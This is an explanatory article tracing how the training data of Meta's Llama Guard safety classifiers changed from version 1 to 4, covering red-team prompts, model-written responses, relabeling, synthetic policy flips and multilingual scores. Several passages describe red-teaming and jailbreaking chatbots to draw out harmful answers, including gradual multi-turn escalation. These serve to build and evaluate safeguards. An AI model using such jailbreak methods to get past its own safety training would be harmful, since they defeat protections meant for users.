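# How the training data of Meta's Llama Guard models changed, from Llama Guard 1 to Llama Guard 4

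## What a Llama Guard model is and what one training example contains

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers, also called guard models, that Meta released between December 2023 and April 2025. Each model reads either a user's message to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further.

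Llama Guard models are language models. Meta starts from one of its Llama models, which has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and trains it further on a much smaller set of conversations that come with the right verdicts. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and "training data" here means the examples used in it. One example has several parts, and a person may have written one part and a model another, so it would be too simple to say that the data was first produced by people and later by Llama.

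### Between the user and the chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot can put a guard model in two places. In input filtering, the guard model checks the user's message before the chatbot receives it, and the company's software can stop the message if the verdict is "unsafe". In output filtering, the guard model checks the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In both cases the guard model only supplies the verdict, and the company decides how to respond, such as with a refusal, a warning or a log entry.

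Meta describes the trade-off between input and output filtering in its model card for Llama Guard 4, the document published with the model to describe its training, tests and limits. A copy is in project-free-llama's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Input filtering catches unsafe material early. Output filtering lets the chatbot try to answer an unsafe question safely, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta's general advice, in *Llama Protections*, is to check all inputs to a language model and all its outputs.

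Judging the user's message is called prompt classification, and judging the chatbot's answer is called response classification. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced this distinction in *Llama Guard*, the paper on the first version. They found that none of the moderation tools they examined among those then available, such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's, separated the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what a chatbot replies. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy, and developers could use it only over the internet and could not retrain it for their own purposes.

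To avoid a fixed policy, Meta put the rules in the model's input. With each conversation it classifies, a Llama Guard model receives a list of forbidden categories. This list is the policy text, which developers can edit.

Meta also publishes a separate classifier with a similar name, Llama Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, it needs no special prompt structure and labels a string of text "benign" or "malicious". Its training data is a separate topic.

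### One example, part by part

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, includes a harmless sample conversation to show developers how to format a request to the finished model. The user asks what colour an apple is, with image data attached, and the chatbot answers that it is red. The user then asks about the sky, and the chatbot answers that it is blue. A training example, as Inan and colleagues describe it, has the same basic layout, with the answer Llama Guard should give added at the end.

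The text begins with an instruction to check the "Agent" (chatbot) messages for unsafe content. Replacing "Agent" with "User" changes the task to prompt classification. The same model does both tasks, depending on the wording of the instruction.

The policy text comes next, between two marker lines. In the apple example, it is just a list of fourteen category names, from "S1: Violent Crimes" to "S14: Code Interpreter Abuse". Developers can also add a description under each name, and these descriptions have varied considerably. Meta's policy text for version 1 lists what a chatbot should not do and what it can do in each category. Under Criminal Planning, for example, a chatbot can help people understand how crimes happen, as long as the answer is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap.

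For version 4, Meta has published two slightly different sets of category descriptions. The documentation defines Specialized Advice as financial, medical or legal advice. The card that project-free-llama reposted adds responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Neither document specifies which wording the training examples contained. The card also describes every category as a kind of response, although the model judges users' messages against the same list, so some person or system had to decide when a request alone counts as a violation.

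The conversation follows the policy text, with each message marked as the user's or the agent's. For response classification, the conversation must also include the user's message, because it supplies context. For prompt classification, Meta tells developers to leave out the agent's answer.

The prompt ends with an instruction to assess only the last agent message, here the one about the sky. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", list the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

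The expected output comes next. For the blue sky example, it is the single word "safe". If the answer had broken the first two rules, the expected output would have been "unsafe" followed by "S1,S2". This verdict, with any codes, is the label. Training adjusts the model to make the correct label a more probable continuation of the text before it. The finished model then gives its verdict by continuing the text it receives. In version 1, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can be used as a score. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can flag only messages with high scores.

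The two tasks need separate labels because a chatbot can give an unsafe answer to a safe question. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the Criminal Planning category.

The label also depends on the policy text. If a developer deletes Criminal Planning from the list, the tiger answer no longer breaks any rule and the correct label becomes "safe". Inan and colleagues altered some of their training examples to teach the model to respect such edits. In some, they removed categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers between examples so that the model could not memorise which number went with which harm.

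### Who can write each part

The first Llama Guard dataset was only partly synthetic, meaning that a model wrote some of it. Inan and colleagues took prompts written by people from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations between people and an AI model. They discarded the original answers and had an internal version of Llama write new ones, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally probes models for harmful behaviour, decided the labels. The policy text came from a taxonomy the researchers had drawn up, and the alterations just described then changed it from example to example, sometimes changing the label too.

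People wrote the prompts in that dataset and the red team judged the examples, but a model wrote the responses, so neither "human-made" nor "synthetic" describes the whole dataset. The labels can still be trusted, because a person can judge a model's response as carefully as a human's, and chatbot responses are arguably the right material for training a classifier meant to check chatbots. Using model-written labels is a bigger change, because the guard model then learns from another model's classifications of what is unsafe. Model-written prompts have a different problem, which is that they may not resemble what real users type.

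Later versions add images, and these too can come from a person or a machine. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 does not support evaluating AI-generated images.

### Recall, false positive rate and F1

Meta reports the models' performance using a few standard measures. To illustrate them, suppose a test set holds 100 chatbot answers, 20 unsafe and 80 safe. A guard model flags 18 answers as unsafe, 14 correctly and 4 incorrectly.

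Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the model catches, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe examples that it wrongly flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are unsafe, here 14 out of 18, or about 78%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 / (0.78 + 0.70) ≈ 0.74

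The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the one case it is most confident about.

However, F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the test set. If the test set had 800 safe answers instead of 80, the same guard model would still have a recall of 70% and an FPR of 5%. But 5% of 800 is 40 false alarms, so precision would drop to 14 out of 54 and F1 to about 0.38. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between test sets with different mixes.

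### The releases

Numbers such as "8B" in the table give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Released | Base model | Categories | Languages | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | English | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | English | Text |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Eight | Text |
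| Llama Guard 3-1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Multilingual | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B-Vision | 13 | Multilingual for text alone | Text and one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | Eight for text alone, English with images | Text and several images |

The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. From version 2 on, the categories follow the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium. Meta added the fourteenth category, Code Interpreter Abuse, for chatbots that can run code. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* card lists search and code interpreters among the model's intended uses. The table leaves out Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a compressed version of the 1B model for phones.

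Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a "mixture of experts" model in which many layers contain one block that processes all text and sixteen others from which a router chooses. Meta deleted the sixteen blocks and the router, kept the shared block, and fine-tuned the remaining model without further general training. According to the model card reposted by project-free-llama, the fine-tuning data blended the data from Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision with new multi-image and multilingual examples. Anything that people or models contributed to the third generation's data may therefore also be in the fourth's.

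Meta (2025) announced Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, and as of December 2026 no successor is publicly known. Meta's newer models are called Muse. On 22 September 2026, the front page of its developer site listed several of them but no new guard model, and the safety menu still linked to the Llama protection tools. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a home computer. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta urges developers to add guardrails but doesn't recommend a particular guard model, and the released files don't include one. The card also mentions tests of Glimmer with safeguards that filter prompts and responses, but doesn't name them. Meta may well have a newer classifier in house.

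### Which documents exist

Almost all the evidence about the training data comes from Meta. Llama Guard 1, 3 Vision and 3-1B-INT4 each have a research paper. Llama Guard 3-8B has a model card and a passage in Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models. Llama Guard 2 and 4 have only model cards. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation page covers the prompt format and refers readers to the card for details of the model.

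A model card may give only a few lines to details that a paper can explain in full, such as who wrote the prompts and how the annotators worked. The Llama Guard 4 card describes the model's new data in two bullet points and a ratio of roughly three parts text-only data to one part data with images.

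## The English conversations behind Llama Guard 1 and 2

Llama Guard 1's training set is the easiest in the family to analyze because the model has both a research paper and a model card. Meta reused the set's English conversations in versions 2 and 3. Most, perhaps all, of the prompts came from paid workers in the United States who were trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

### Opening messages from crowdworkers

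*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gathered the conversations. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models and tried to provoke offensive or harmful answers. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They picked their own topics, and Anthropic encouraged them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant material. After every message, they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Most conversations ran for one to four turns, and Anthropic released 38,961 of them.

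Inan and colleagues at Meta kept only the worker's first message from each conversation. They don't give a reason, but a worker's later messages respond to what Anthropic's model had just written, so they would make little sense after a different answer. The first message is also the only one the worker wrote before seeing any model output.

Meta's dataset contains only the opening prompt of each conversation, so if a worker began innocently and made the harmful request two turns later, the dataset misses that request. This may be one reason why Meta's labellers judged 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts in the finished dataset (52%) to be safe, although the people who wrote them were trying to provoke harmful answers. Another likely reason is that the workers had a wider idea of bad behaviour than Meta's six categories. Ganguli and colleagues found that the attacks also drew out subtler answers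 that were unethical but not violent. A request for help with cheating in an exam, for example, would break none of Meta's rules. Many of the "safe" prompts are therefore probably half-finished or failed provocations, and they are not a sample of ordinary chatbot use.

Human-written attacks aren't necessarily varied either. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that some used templates, which makes many attacks redundant. Inan and colleagues mention discarding badly formatted examples but not near-duplicates. They also don't explain how they got from Anthropic's 38,961 conversations to 13,997 prompts.

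### New answers and new labels

An internal Llama model wrote replacements for the discarded answers. Meta adds in its model card for Llama Guard 1 that it used jailbreaking techniques, which word a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Llama models normally refuse many harmful requests, and a classifier trained only on refusals would have no unsafe answers to learn from.

Anthropic's models had written the answers that Meta discarded, so both the original answers and their replacements were synthetic.

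Anthropic's data also included the crowdworkers' judgments, but Meta could not have used them as labels. The workers recorded only which of two answers was more harmful, and both might be harmless or both very harmful. Anthropic gave them no definition of "harmful". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from Anthropic, found that the company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

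So Meta's in-house red team labelled everything from scratch. Each prompt-response pair received four labels: whether the prompt was safe, the prompt's category, whether the response was safe, and the response's category. The counts were as follows.

| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
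| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 |

Criminal Planning accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts, even though Inan and colleagues define it as a leftover category for crimes that don't fit any of the other five. Only 89 prompts are about suicide and self-harm, and perhaps 67 of those went into fine-tuning. The workers' freedom to choose topics probably explains some of this imbalance. Crimes are easy to think of when trying to provoke a chatbot (Bai and colleagues use a bank robbery as their example), and Anthropic had told workers to avoid subjects they found too upsetting.

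There are 7,447 unsafe responses but only 6,769 unsafe prompts, so at least 678 pairs combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response, like the question about buying a tiger that was answered with advice to steal one. The true number is probably higher, because each refusal of an unsafe prompt reduces the difference between the two totals. These pairs help teach the model not to judge a response by its prompt alone.

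The policy text is harder to match to the labels. Inan and colleagues write that the red team followed the category definitions in their paper, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 1 gives developers different wording to put into the model's input. For example, a chatbot might urge an adult to have another glass of wine. The paper's category for controlled substances covers statements that encourage people to consume them illegally, so it does not cover this one. In the documentation, a chatbot should not encourage people to consume regulated substances at all, and alcohol is on the list. If Meta trained the model with the documentation's wording and the paper's labels, some examples taught it to give a verdict that the policy in its input did not support.

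### Somewhere around ten thousand examples

Inan and colleagues randomly split the 13,997 pairs 3:1 between fine-tuning and evaluation, which leaves about 10,500 for fine-tuning. In the model card, however, Meta reports about 13,000 training examples.

In the model card, Meta also lists a second source of prompts besides Anthropic's, "redteaming examples that we have collected in house". Inan and colleagues mention no such examples, and in their account the red team only labels. If the extra examples exist and the paper leaves them out, they could account for the difference of about 2,500. But Meta may instead have rounded 13,997 down and forgotten to subtract the quarter used for evaluation. Both documents may describe the same work, since each includes a remark that this red-team effort was separate from the red-teaming of Meta's production models. If so, whoever wrote the card mistakenly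 described the red team as having collected the examples it labelled.

The details of the training run don't settle the matter. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text sequences and adjusts its parameters. Inan and colleagues trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 2 on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), which they call roughly one epoch, or one pass through the training set. They used a "model parallelism" of 1, meaning that each GPU held a complete copy of the model. The eight copies would normally process different sequences at the same time, so the batch size of 2 is most likely per GPU, which would give 500 × 2 × 8 = 8,000 sequences.

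| Candidate size | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 sequences | 500 steps, if 2 is the batch size for the whole machine |
| 8,000 sequences | 500 steps, if 2 is the batch size for each GPU |
| About 10,500 pairs | Three quarters of 13,997 |
| About 13,000 examples | Meta's model card |
| About 21,000 examples | Three quarters of 13,997, with each pair used for both tasks |

The last row is there because every pair can produce two training examples, one for prompt classification and one for response classification. Inan and colleagues don't say whether they used both, or whether the copies of examples with categories removed replaced the originals or were added to them. One sequence could also hold up to 4,096 tokens, enough for several short conversations with their policy texts, so 8,000 sequences might contain many more than 8,000 examples.

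The run is therefore compatible with a slightly incomplete pass over 10,500 pairs, but also with larger sets. It's fair to think of the first Llama Guard dataset as roughly ten thousand labelled pairs. That is small for a language model, and Inan and colleagues describe it as low in volume. The doubt over the in-house examples makes little difference to who wrote the prompts, since people presumably wrote the red team's examples too, but it means the share from Anthropic could be anything from about 80% to 100%.

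### Which Anthropic dataset

Meta's documents use different names for the source of the prompts. Inan and colleagues call it Anthropic's human preference data about harmlessness and cite Ganguli and colleagues. In the first model card it is just "the Anthropic dataset". On 29 February 2024, in *Update README.md*, a Hugging Face employee, mishig, proposed a one-line change to the card to add a link to the hh-rlhf dataset, and a colleague accepted it a week later. In the card for Llama Guard 3-8B, Meta used the name hh-rlhf and cited Bai and colleagues instead of Ganguli and colleagues.

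The two Anthropic papers describe overlapping work, and both direct readers to the same hh-rlhf repository. Ganguli and colleagues count 17,739 attacks on one version of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, far more than on any other. They say they needed comparisons from it to train a harmlessness preference model, which scores how harmful an answer is. Bai and colleagues report 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from a model of the same size, which they trained to behave as if it had the same kind of prompt as that version. The two papers are very probably counting the same conversations, each of which produced several comparisons.

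The wider name is ambiguous because it covers two kinds of data. The two h's stand for "helpful" and "harmless", and Bai and colleagues collected 118,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming. For the helpfulness part, workers asked for things like advice or help with editing a document. If Meta had drawn prompts from all of hh-rlhf, the Llama Guard data would contain thousands of these everyday requests, and a guard model could learn from them what harmless use looks like. The red-teaming part alone would supply very few. The Llama Guard paper's description of the version 1 data is specific enough to trust, and it points to the red-teaming part. The phrase in the version 3 card, "prompts from the hh-rlhf dataset", doesn't specify which part Meta used for anything it added later.

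### From six categories to eleven

The model card for Llama Guard 2 (Meta's Llama Team, 2024), reposted as *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, describes the model's training data in two sentences. The first says that the team started with the Llama Guard 1 training set and obtained new labels for it, using eleven categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy, but doesn't mention who or what supplied the labels.

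A program could not have produced them by renaming the old ones. The table lists the old categories beside the new ones with similar descriptions.

| Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | Violent Crimes; Hate |
| Criminal Planning | Violent Crimes; Non-Violent Crimes; Sex-Related Crimes |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | Non-Violent Crimes; Indiscriminate Weapons |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Non-Violent Crimes |
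| Sexual Content | Sexual Content; Child Sexual Exploitation |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| No equivalent | Specialized Advice; Privacy; Intellectual Property |

Inan and colleagues gave arson, kidnapping and theft as examples of Criminal Planning. The new taxonomy classifies kidnapping as a violent crime and arson and theft as non-violent crimes, so a person or a program had to reread all 3,915 Criminal Planning prompts to sort them.

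The examples labeled "safe" under version 1's rules needed rereading as well. A chatbot response telling a user which tax deductions to claim broke no rule in version 1, but it counts as specialized financial or legal advice in version 2, so its label becomes "unsafe". Other labels had to change from "unsafe" to "safe". When a user mentioned wanting to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues counted any response without a link to health resources as a violation. The Llama Guard 2 category covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a supportive reply without a link would become "safe".

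Relabeling the conversations could only identify examples they already contained, and Anthropic's workers had not systematically asked about copyright or investments. The Llama Team published no counts for the eleven categories, so outsiders can't know how many examples of Specialized Advice, Privacy or Intellectual Property the old data contained, or whether Meta had to find more elsewhere.

### Elections, defamation and the fourteenth category

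The MLCommons taxonomy had thirteen categories at the time. The Llama Team left out Elections and Defamation because judging them requires up-to-date facts and a way to check whether a statement is true. If a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at eight, the conversation alone doesn't show whether this is harmful misinformation, because that depends on the place and the year. The same is true of a claim that a named person has a criminal record. A correct label for such an example could be wrong a year later, and a classifier with fixed training data can't account for the change. The team recommended combining Llama Guard 2 with other tools, such as a system that retrieves relevant documents first.

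Three months later Meta added both categories, Defamation and Elections, to Llama Guard 3-8B anyway. Their definitions still depend on facts, which had worried the Llama Team. Defamation has to be "verifiably false", and election content has to be factually incorrect. Meta still advises developers who care a lot about Defamation, Elections or Intellectual Property to use more complex systems, and describes Llama Guard 3 as a good baseline for generic use. Meta seems to have decided that unreliable classification in the two new categories was better than none. Llama Guard 2 had already covered Intellectual Property despite similar problems.

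Meta gives two counts of Llama Guard 3's categories. The 3-8B model card lists fourteen and describes all but the last, Code Interpreter Abuse. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation for Llama Guard 3 lists thirteen categories that the model was trained on. A developer who copied the policy text from that documentation would therefore run the 8B model without a category that Meta trained it to recognise.

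### Policy texts that reverse the verdict

The Llama Team also added a new kind of synthetic data to make the model adapt better to different policies. The team took existing examples, kept the conversations unchanged, and had Llama 2 70B, a much larger language model, write alternative policy descriptions that would flip the labels.

The team gives no example, so this one is invented. A user asks how to save for retirement, and the chatbot answers that they should put 15% of their salary into an index fund. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 2, the rule for Specialized Advice (category S5) is that AI models should not create content with specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Under this rule, the answer is labelled "unsafe" with category S5. Meta then asks Llama 2 70B to rewrite the category description so that the same answer would be acceptable. The model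 might write that AI models should not recommend shares in a particular company but can give general guidance on savings and pensions. The new training example consists of the old conversation, the new description and the label "safe".

The method can also change a label from "safe" to "unsafe". A pancake recipe breaks none of the eleven rules, but it would break a version of Specialized Advice that forbade all guidance about food.

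The Llama Team calls these "hard samples". A guard model trained on only one policy can do well by learning what harmful conversations tend to look like, without relying much on the list of rules. This shortcut fails with flipped policies, because the same retirement advice appears once as "unsafe" and once as "safe", possibly under the same category name, and only the description determines which verdict is correct.

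Llama Guard 1 had a simpler defence against the same shortcut, in which a program deleted categories from the policy text and adjusted the label to match. This needed no language model, but it could only change labels from "unsafe" to "safe", and it could only keep or delete whole categories. A model could learn to handle these deletions using the category names alone, without the descriptions under them. A rewritten policy can change what counts as a violation within a category, which is closer to what developers do when they adapt the rules to their own product.

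The removal rule had another weakness. Meta appears to have given each prompt and each response a single category, although the output format allows several, because the counts in each column of the version 1 table add up to exactly 13,997. Inan and colleagues wanted answers that help someone plan an assault to go under Violence & Hate rather than Criminal Planning. If the program deleted Violence & Hate, it would change the label of such an answer to "safe", but Criminal Planning could still be on the list, with its rule against helping people plan crimes. The model would then learn to approve an answer that the remaining text plainly forbids. How often this happened depends on how many examples the program altered, which Inan and colleagues don't report.

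The new label for a flipped policy is correct only if Llama 2 70B wrote a policy that reverses the verdict. If asked to permit the retirement advice, the model might write a vague description that still forbids it, and the example would then have the wrong label. The Llama Team doesn't mention checking the rewritten policies, or how many it used.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier method left room for improvement. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 1 on a public OpenAI dataset labelled with OpenAI's own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall at every possible threshold and equals 1 for a perfect model. Llama Guard 1 scored 0.837 with Meta's six categories in the input and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and brief descriptions. It reached 0.872 only after the researchers added two to four examples for each category.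 Giving the model the categories used to label the dataset had therefore changed its performance very little. However, the two policies overlap a good deal, which limits how much a change of rules could have helped.

Even after Meta had added the flipped policies, Llama Guard 2 did not follow every rule it was given. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the developer celmore25 described trying to stop a bank's chatbot from discussing politics or JP Morgan's competitors. In the test conversation, a customer asked about savings accounts and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs, and the model classified it as "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team replied in May 2024 that synthetic training data had made the model better at following the taxonomies of other moderation datasets, but that it could still struggle with categories far from ordinary content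 moderation.

The Meta employee also tried to fix the example. The model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.020 with the original wording and 0.148 with a longer rule that named Goldman Sachs as a competitor. Adding a sentence that said the conversation involved a competitor and therefore engaged with one raised the probability to 0.202. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the verdict would have stayed "safe" each time unless the developer lowered the threshold.

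One failed conversation is weak evidence, but Meta's explanation fits the way it built the data. Llama 2 70B could vary the rules freely, but the conversations were mostly the same provocations that Anthropic's workers had typed in 2021 and 2022. Llama Guard 2 was trained on unusual rules about violence, drugs and crime, but presumably on very few about rival banks.

### "Additional Llama 3 safety data"

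The two sentences about training data probably don't describe all of it. The Llama Team writes that its validation set, the examples it used to measure performance, came from the Llama Guard 1 validation set and from "held-out samples from the additional Llama 3 safety data". It doesn't explain what this additional data is. "Held-out" normally means that a team kept some examples back and trained on the rest, so the rest of this data was very likely in the Llama Guard 2 training set.

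The documents also differ on which model wrote the responses. Inan and colleagues refer to one internal Llama checkpoint (a saved state of a model), while the first model card refers to "in-house LLaMA models" in the plural. Neither gives a version number. Meta names the versions only in the card for Llama Guard 3-8B, where it describes the English data as Llama 2 and Llama 3 responses to prompts from hh-rlhf and attributes this data to the original Llama Guard. But Llama Guard 1 came out in December 2023, four months before Llama 3. Meta could have used an early internal version of Llama 3 by then, but it seems more likely that the Llama Guard 3-8B card describes the English data as it stood after Llama Guard 2, with a second batch of responses from Llama 3. The "additional Llama 3 safety data" may be this second batch.

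Another detail in the Llama Guard 2 card suggests the same thing. In a note on an overlap with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset that also draws on hh-rlhf, the Llama Team says it used Anthropic's training/test split when it created its internal sets. Inan and colleagues had described a random split of three to one, whereas Bai and colleagues' standard split was 95% training data and 5% test data, or 19 to one. Both accounts can be true if Meta used Anthropic's split for the Llama 3 batch and a random split for the older pairs, or if it sampled randomly in a way that kept Anthropic's training and test data separate.

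If this reading is right, Llama Guard 2 added newer model-written responses to the same kind of human-written prompts. The phrase could also refer to material Meta had prepared for the safety training of Llama 3 itself, in which case people, models or both may have written the prompts.

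## Conversations in languages other than English

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 1 only on English conversations. They warn that most of the text used to train its base model was also in English, and they don't guarantee that Llama Guard 1 works in other languages. The Llama Team doesn't mention adding conversations in other languages for Llama Guard 2. Meta collected new training data so that Llama Guard 3-8B could support seven more languages.

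### What Meta added in version 3

In the model card for Llama Guard 3-8B, Meta describes the new training data as "additional human and synthetically generated data". This data covers new categories and tool use as well as new languages. The multilingual data consists of conversations between a human and an AI, some with one exchange and some with several.

Meta calls this similar to the English data, but Inan and colleagues had kept only the opening message of each English conversation. Either the English set had gained longer conversations by version 3, perhaps along with the newer responses from Llama 3, or Meta is comparing the two loosely. Longer conversations are useful for training a guard model because, in Meta's red teaming, Llama 3 gave more harmful answers over several turns, for example when a user began with a harmless request and escalated gradually.

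Meta gives a little more detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on the Llama 3 language models. It collected some examples specifically for classifying prompts and responses, and reused data from safety fine-tuning, which teaches the Llama 3 chatbots to handle harmful requests. To get more unsafe responses, Meta adjusted its instructions to the language model until the model stopped refusing adversarial prompts. Models therefore wrote at least some of the responses, as they had for the English data.

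The reused data is the best clue to who wrote the prompts. Meta's safety fine-tuning data came mainly from people working for outside vendors. Meta added synthetic attacks by having models write new ones from detailed instructions or alter existing prompts to fit a new kind of attack, but it doesn't mention which languages it did this in. My best reading is that people wrote most of the multilingual prompts and models wrote some, but the evidence is indirect.

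Llama 3's general training in other languages is a reason for caution, because it shows how small the human part of a mixed dataset can be. Meta describes high-quality data from linguists and native speakers there too, but these human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data. Another 44.2% came from existing language datasets, 34.6% was translated reasoning problems, and 18.8% was model responses that Meta had filtered for quality. Llama Guard's data is a different collection, so these percentages don't apply to it.

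For Llama Guard 3, Meta gives neither the human share nor the number of examples in any language. The number matters because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the amount of safety data per language had a large effect on the chatbots' safety. Some languages benefited from training in other languages, while some needed more data of their own.

### Harmless prompts that chatbots refuse

Meta also collected harmless multilingual prompts and responses to reduce false positives, choosing prompts that language models were likely to reject. These sound very similar to the prompts Meta calls "borderline" in the Llama 3 paper. In one English example there, a user wants to steal the spotlight from a best friend. A chatbot may refuse to help because of the word "steal", and a guard model that reacted the same way would flag the message. Training the guard model on such prompts with the label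 "safe" makes it less likely to flag a harmless message because of a single word.

The English data already contained thousands of safe prompts, but nobody had selected them for sounding dangerous.

Meta doesn't explain who wrote the harmless prompts, or whether the responses paired with them are refusals or helpful answers. The type of response makes no difference for prompt classification, but it matters for response classification, because a helpful answer to a suspicious-sounding question is a harder and more useful example of a safe response than a refusal is.

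### The scores by language

Meta tested versions 2 and 3 on its own multilingual test set, combining prompt and response classification.

| Language | F1, version 2 | F1, version 3 | FPR, version 2 | FPR, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 | 0.943 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| German | 0.795 | 0.877 | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.871 | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.873 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
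| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.860 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Thai | 0.822 | 0.834 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

The average F1 rose from 0.823 to 0.876, but Italian accounted for just over half of the total gain. Portuguese and Thai improved by less than 0.02, and Spanish didn't improve.

The Italian false positive rate hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from catching more unsafe examples. If the Italian test set had equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, recall rose from about 54% to about 80%. In Spanish, F1 stayed the same even though version 3 produced more false positives, so it must also have caught slightly more unsafe examples.

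Meta writes in the card that version 3 performs better "with much lower false positive rates". This is true in English, where the rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0%, and in comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrongly flagged between 12% and 21% of the safe examples in these seven languages. But compared with version 2, the average rate outside English only fell from 4.1% to 3.8%, and it rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish. The harmless prompts may still have helped, since the new unsafe examples probably made the model more likely to flag things. Testing this would have required training a version without the harmless prompts, and Meta doesn't report doing so.

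Llama Guard 3 remained weaker outside English, especially at judging responses. It caught 93.1% of unsafe responses in English but 80.5% in the other languages combined. For unsafe prompts, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%. Either a shortage of unsafe multilingual responses in the training data or harder test examples could explain this pattern.

Meta also tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter on both the inputs and the outputs of its largest Llama 3 model. Violations fell by 86% in English, 77% in German, 59% in French, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. French had the best F1 of the seven languages but only a middling reduction in violations. Llama 3's violation rate before filtering may have differed between languages, so these percentages can't be used to rank the languages either.

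### What the base model may explain

Llama Guard 2's scores of 0.911 in French and 0.876 in Spanish are high for a model with no documented safety data in either language. Its base model, Llama 3, probably explains much of this. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it reported that over 5% of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens, or at least 750 billion, were in more than 30 languages other than English. A model pretrained on a large amount of French text can often apply what it learns from English examples to French.

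Meta is less optimistic about such transfer, concluding in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages". But it drew this conclusion from work on chatbots, which have to write a suitable answer, while a guard model only has to recognise a harmful one. Version 2's results suggest that recognition transfers fairly well.

The "additional Llama 3 safety data" that the Llama Team mentions in *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* could also have included other languages, but this seems less likely because Meta intended the first Llama 3 models for use in English.

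Neither explanation accounts for Italian. Version 2 scored 0.14 lower in Italian than in Thai, even though the base model had presumably read more Italian than Thai and Italian is much closer to French and Spanish. The Italian test examples may have been unusual, for instance by containing a lot of defamation or false claims about elections, which version 2 didn't cover. In that case, the biggest gain in the table would come more from the new categories than from the new Italian data.

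The base model also changed between versions. Llama Guard 3-8B started from Llama 3.1, and 8% of that model's pretraining text was multilingual, according to Meta's paper. The new conversations are therefore one of several possible reasons for the gains, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai

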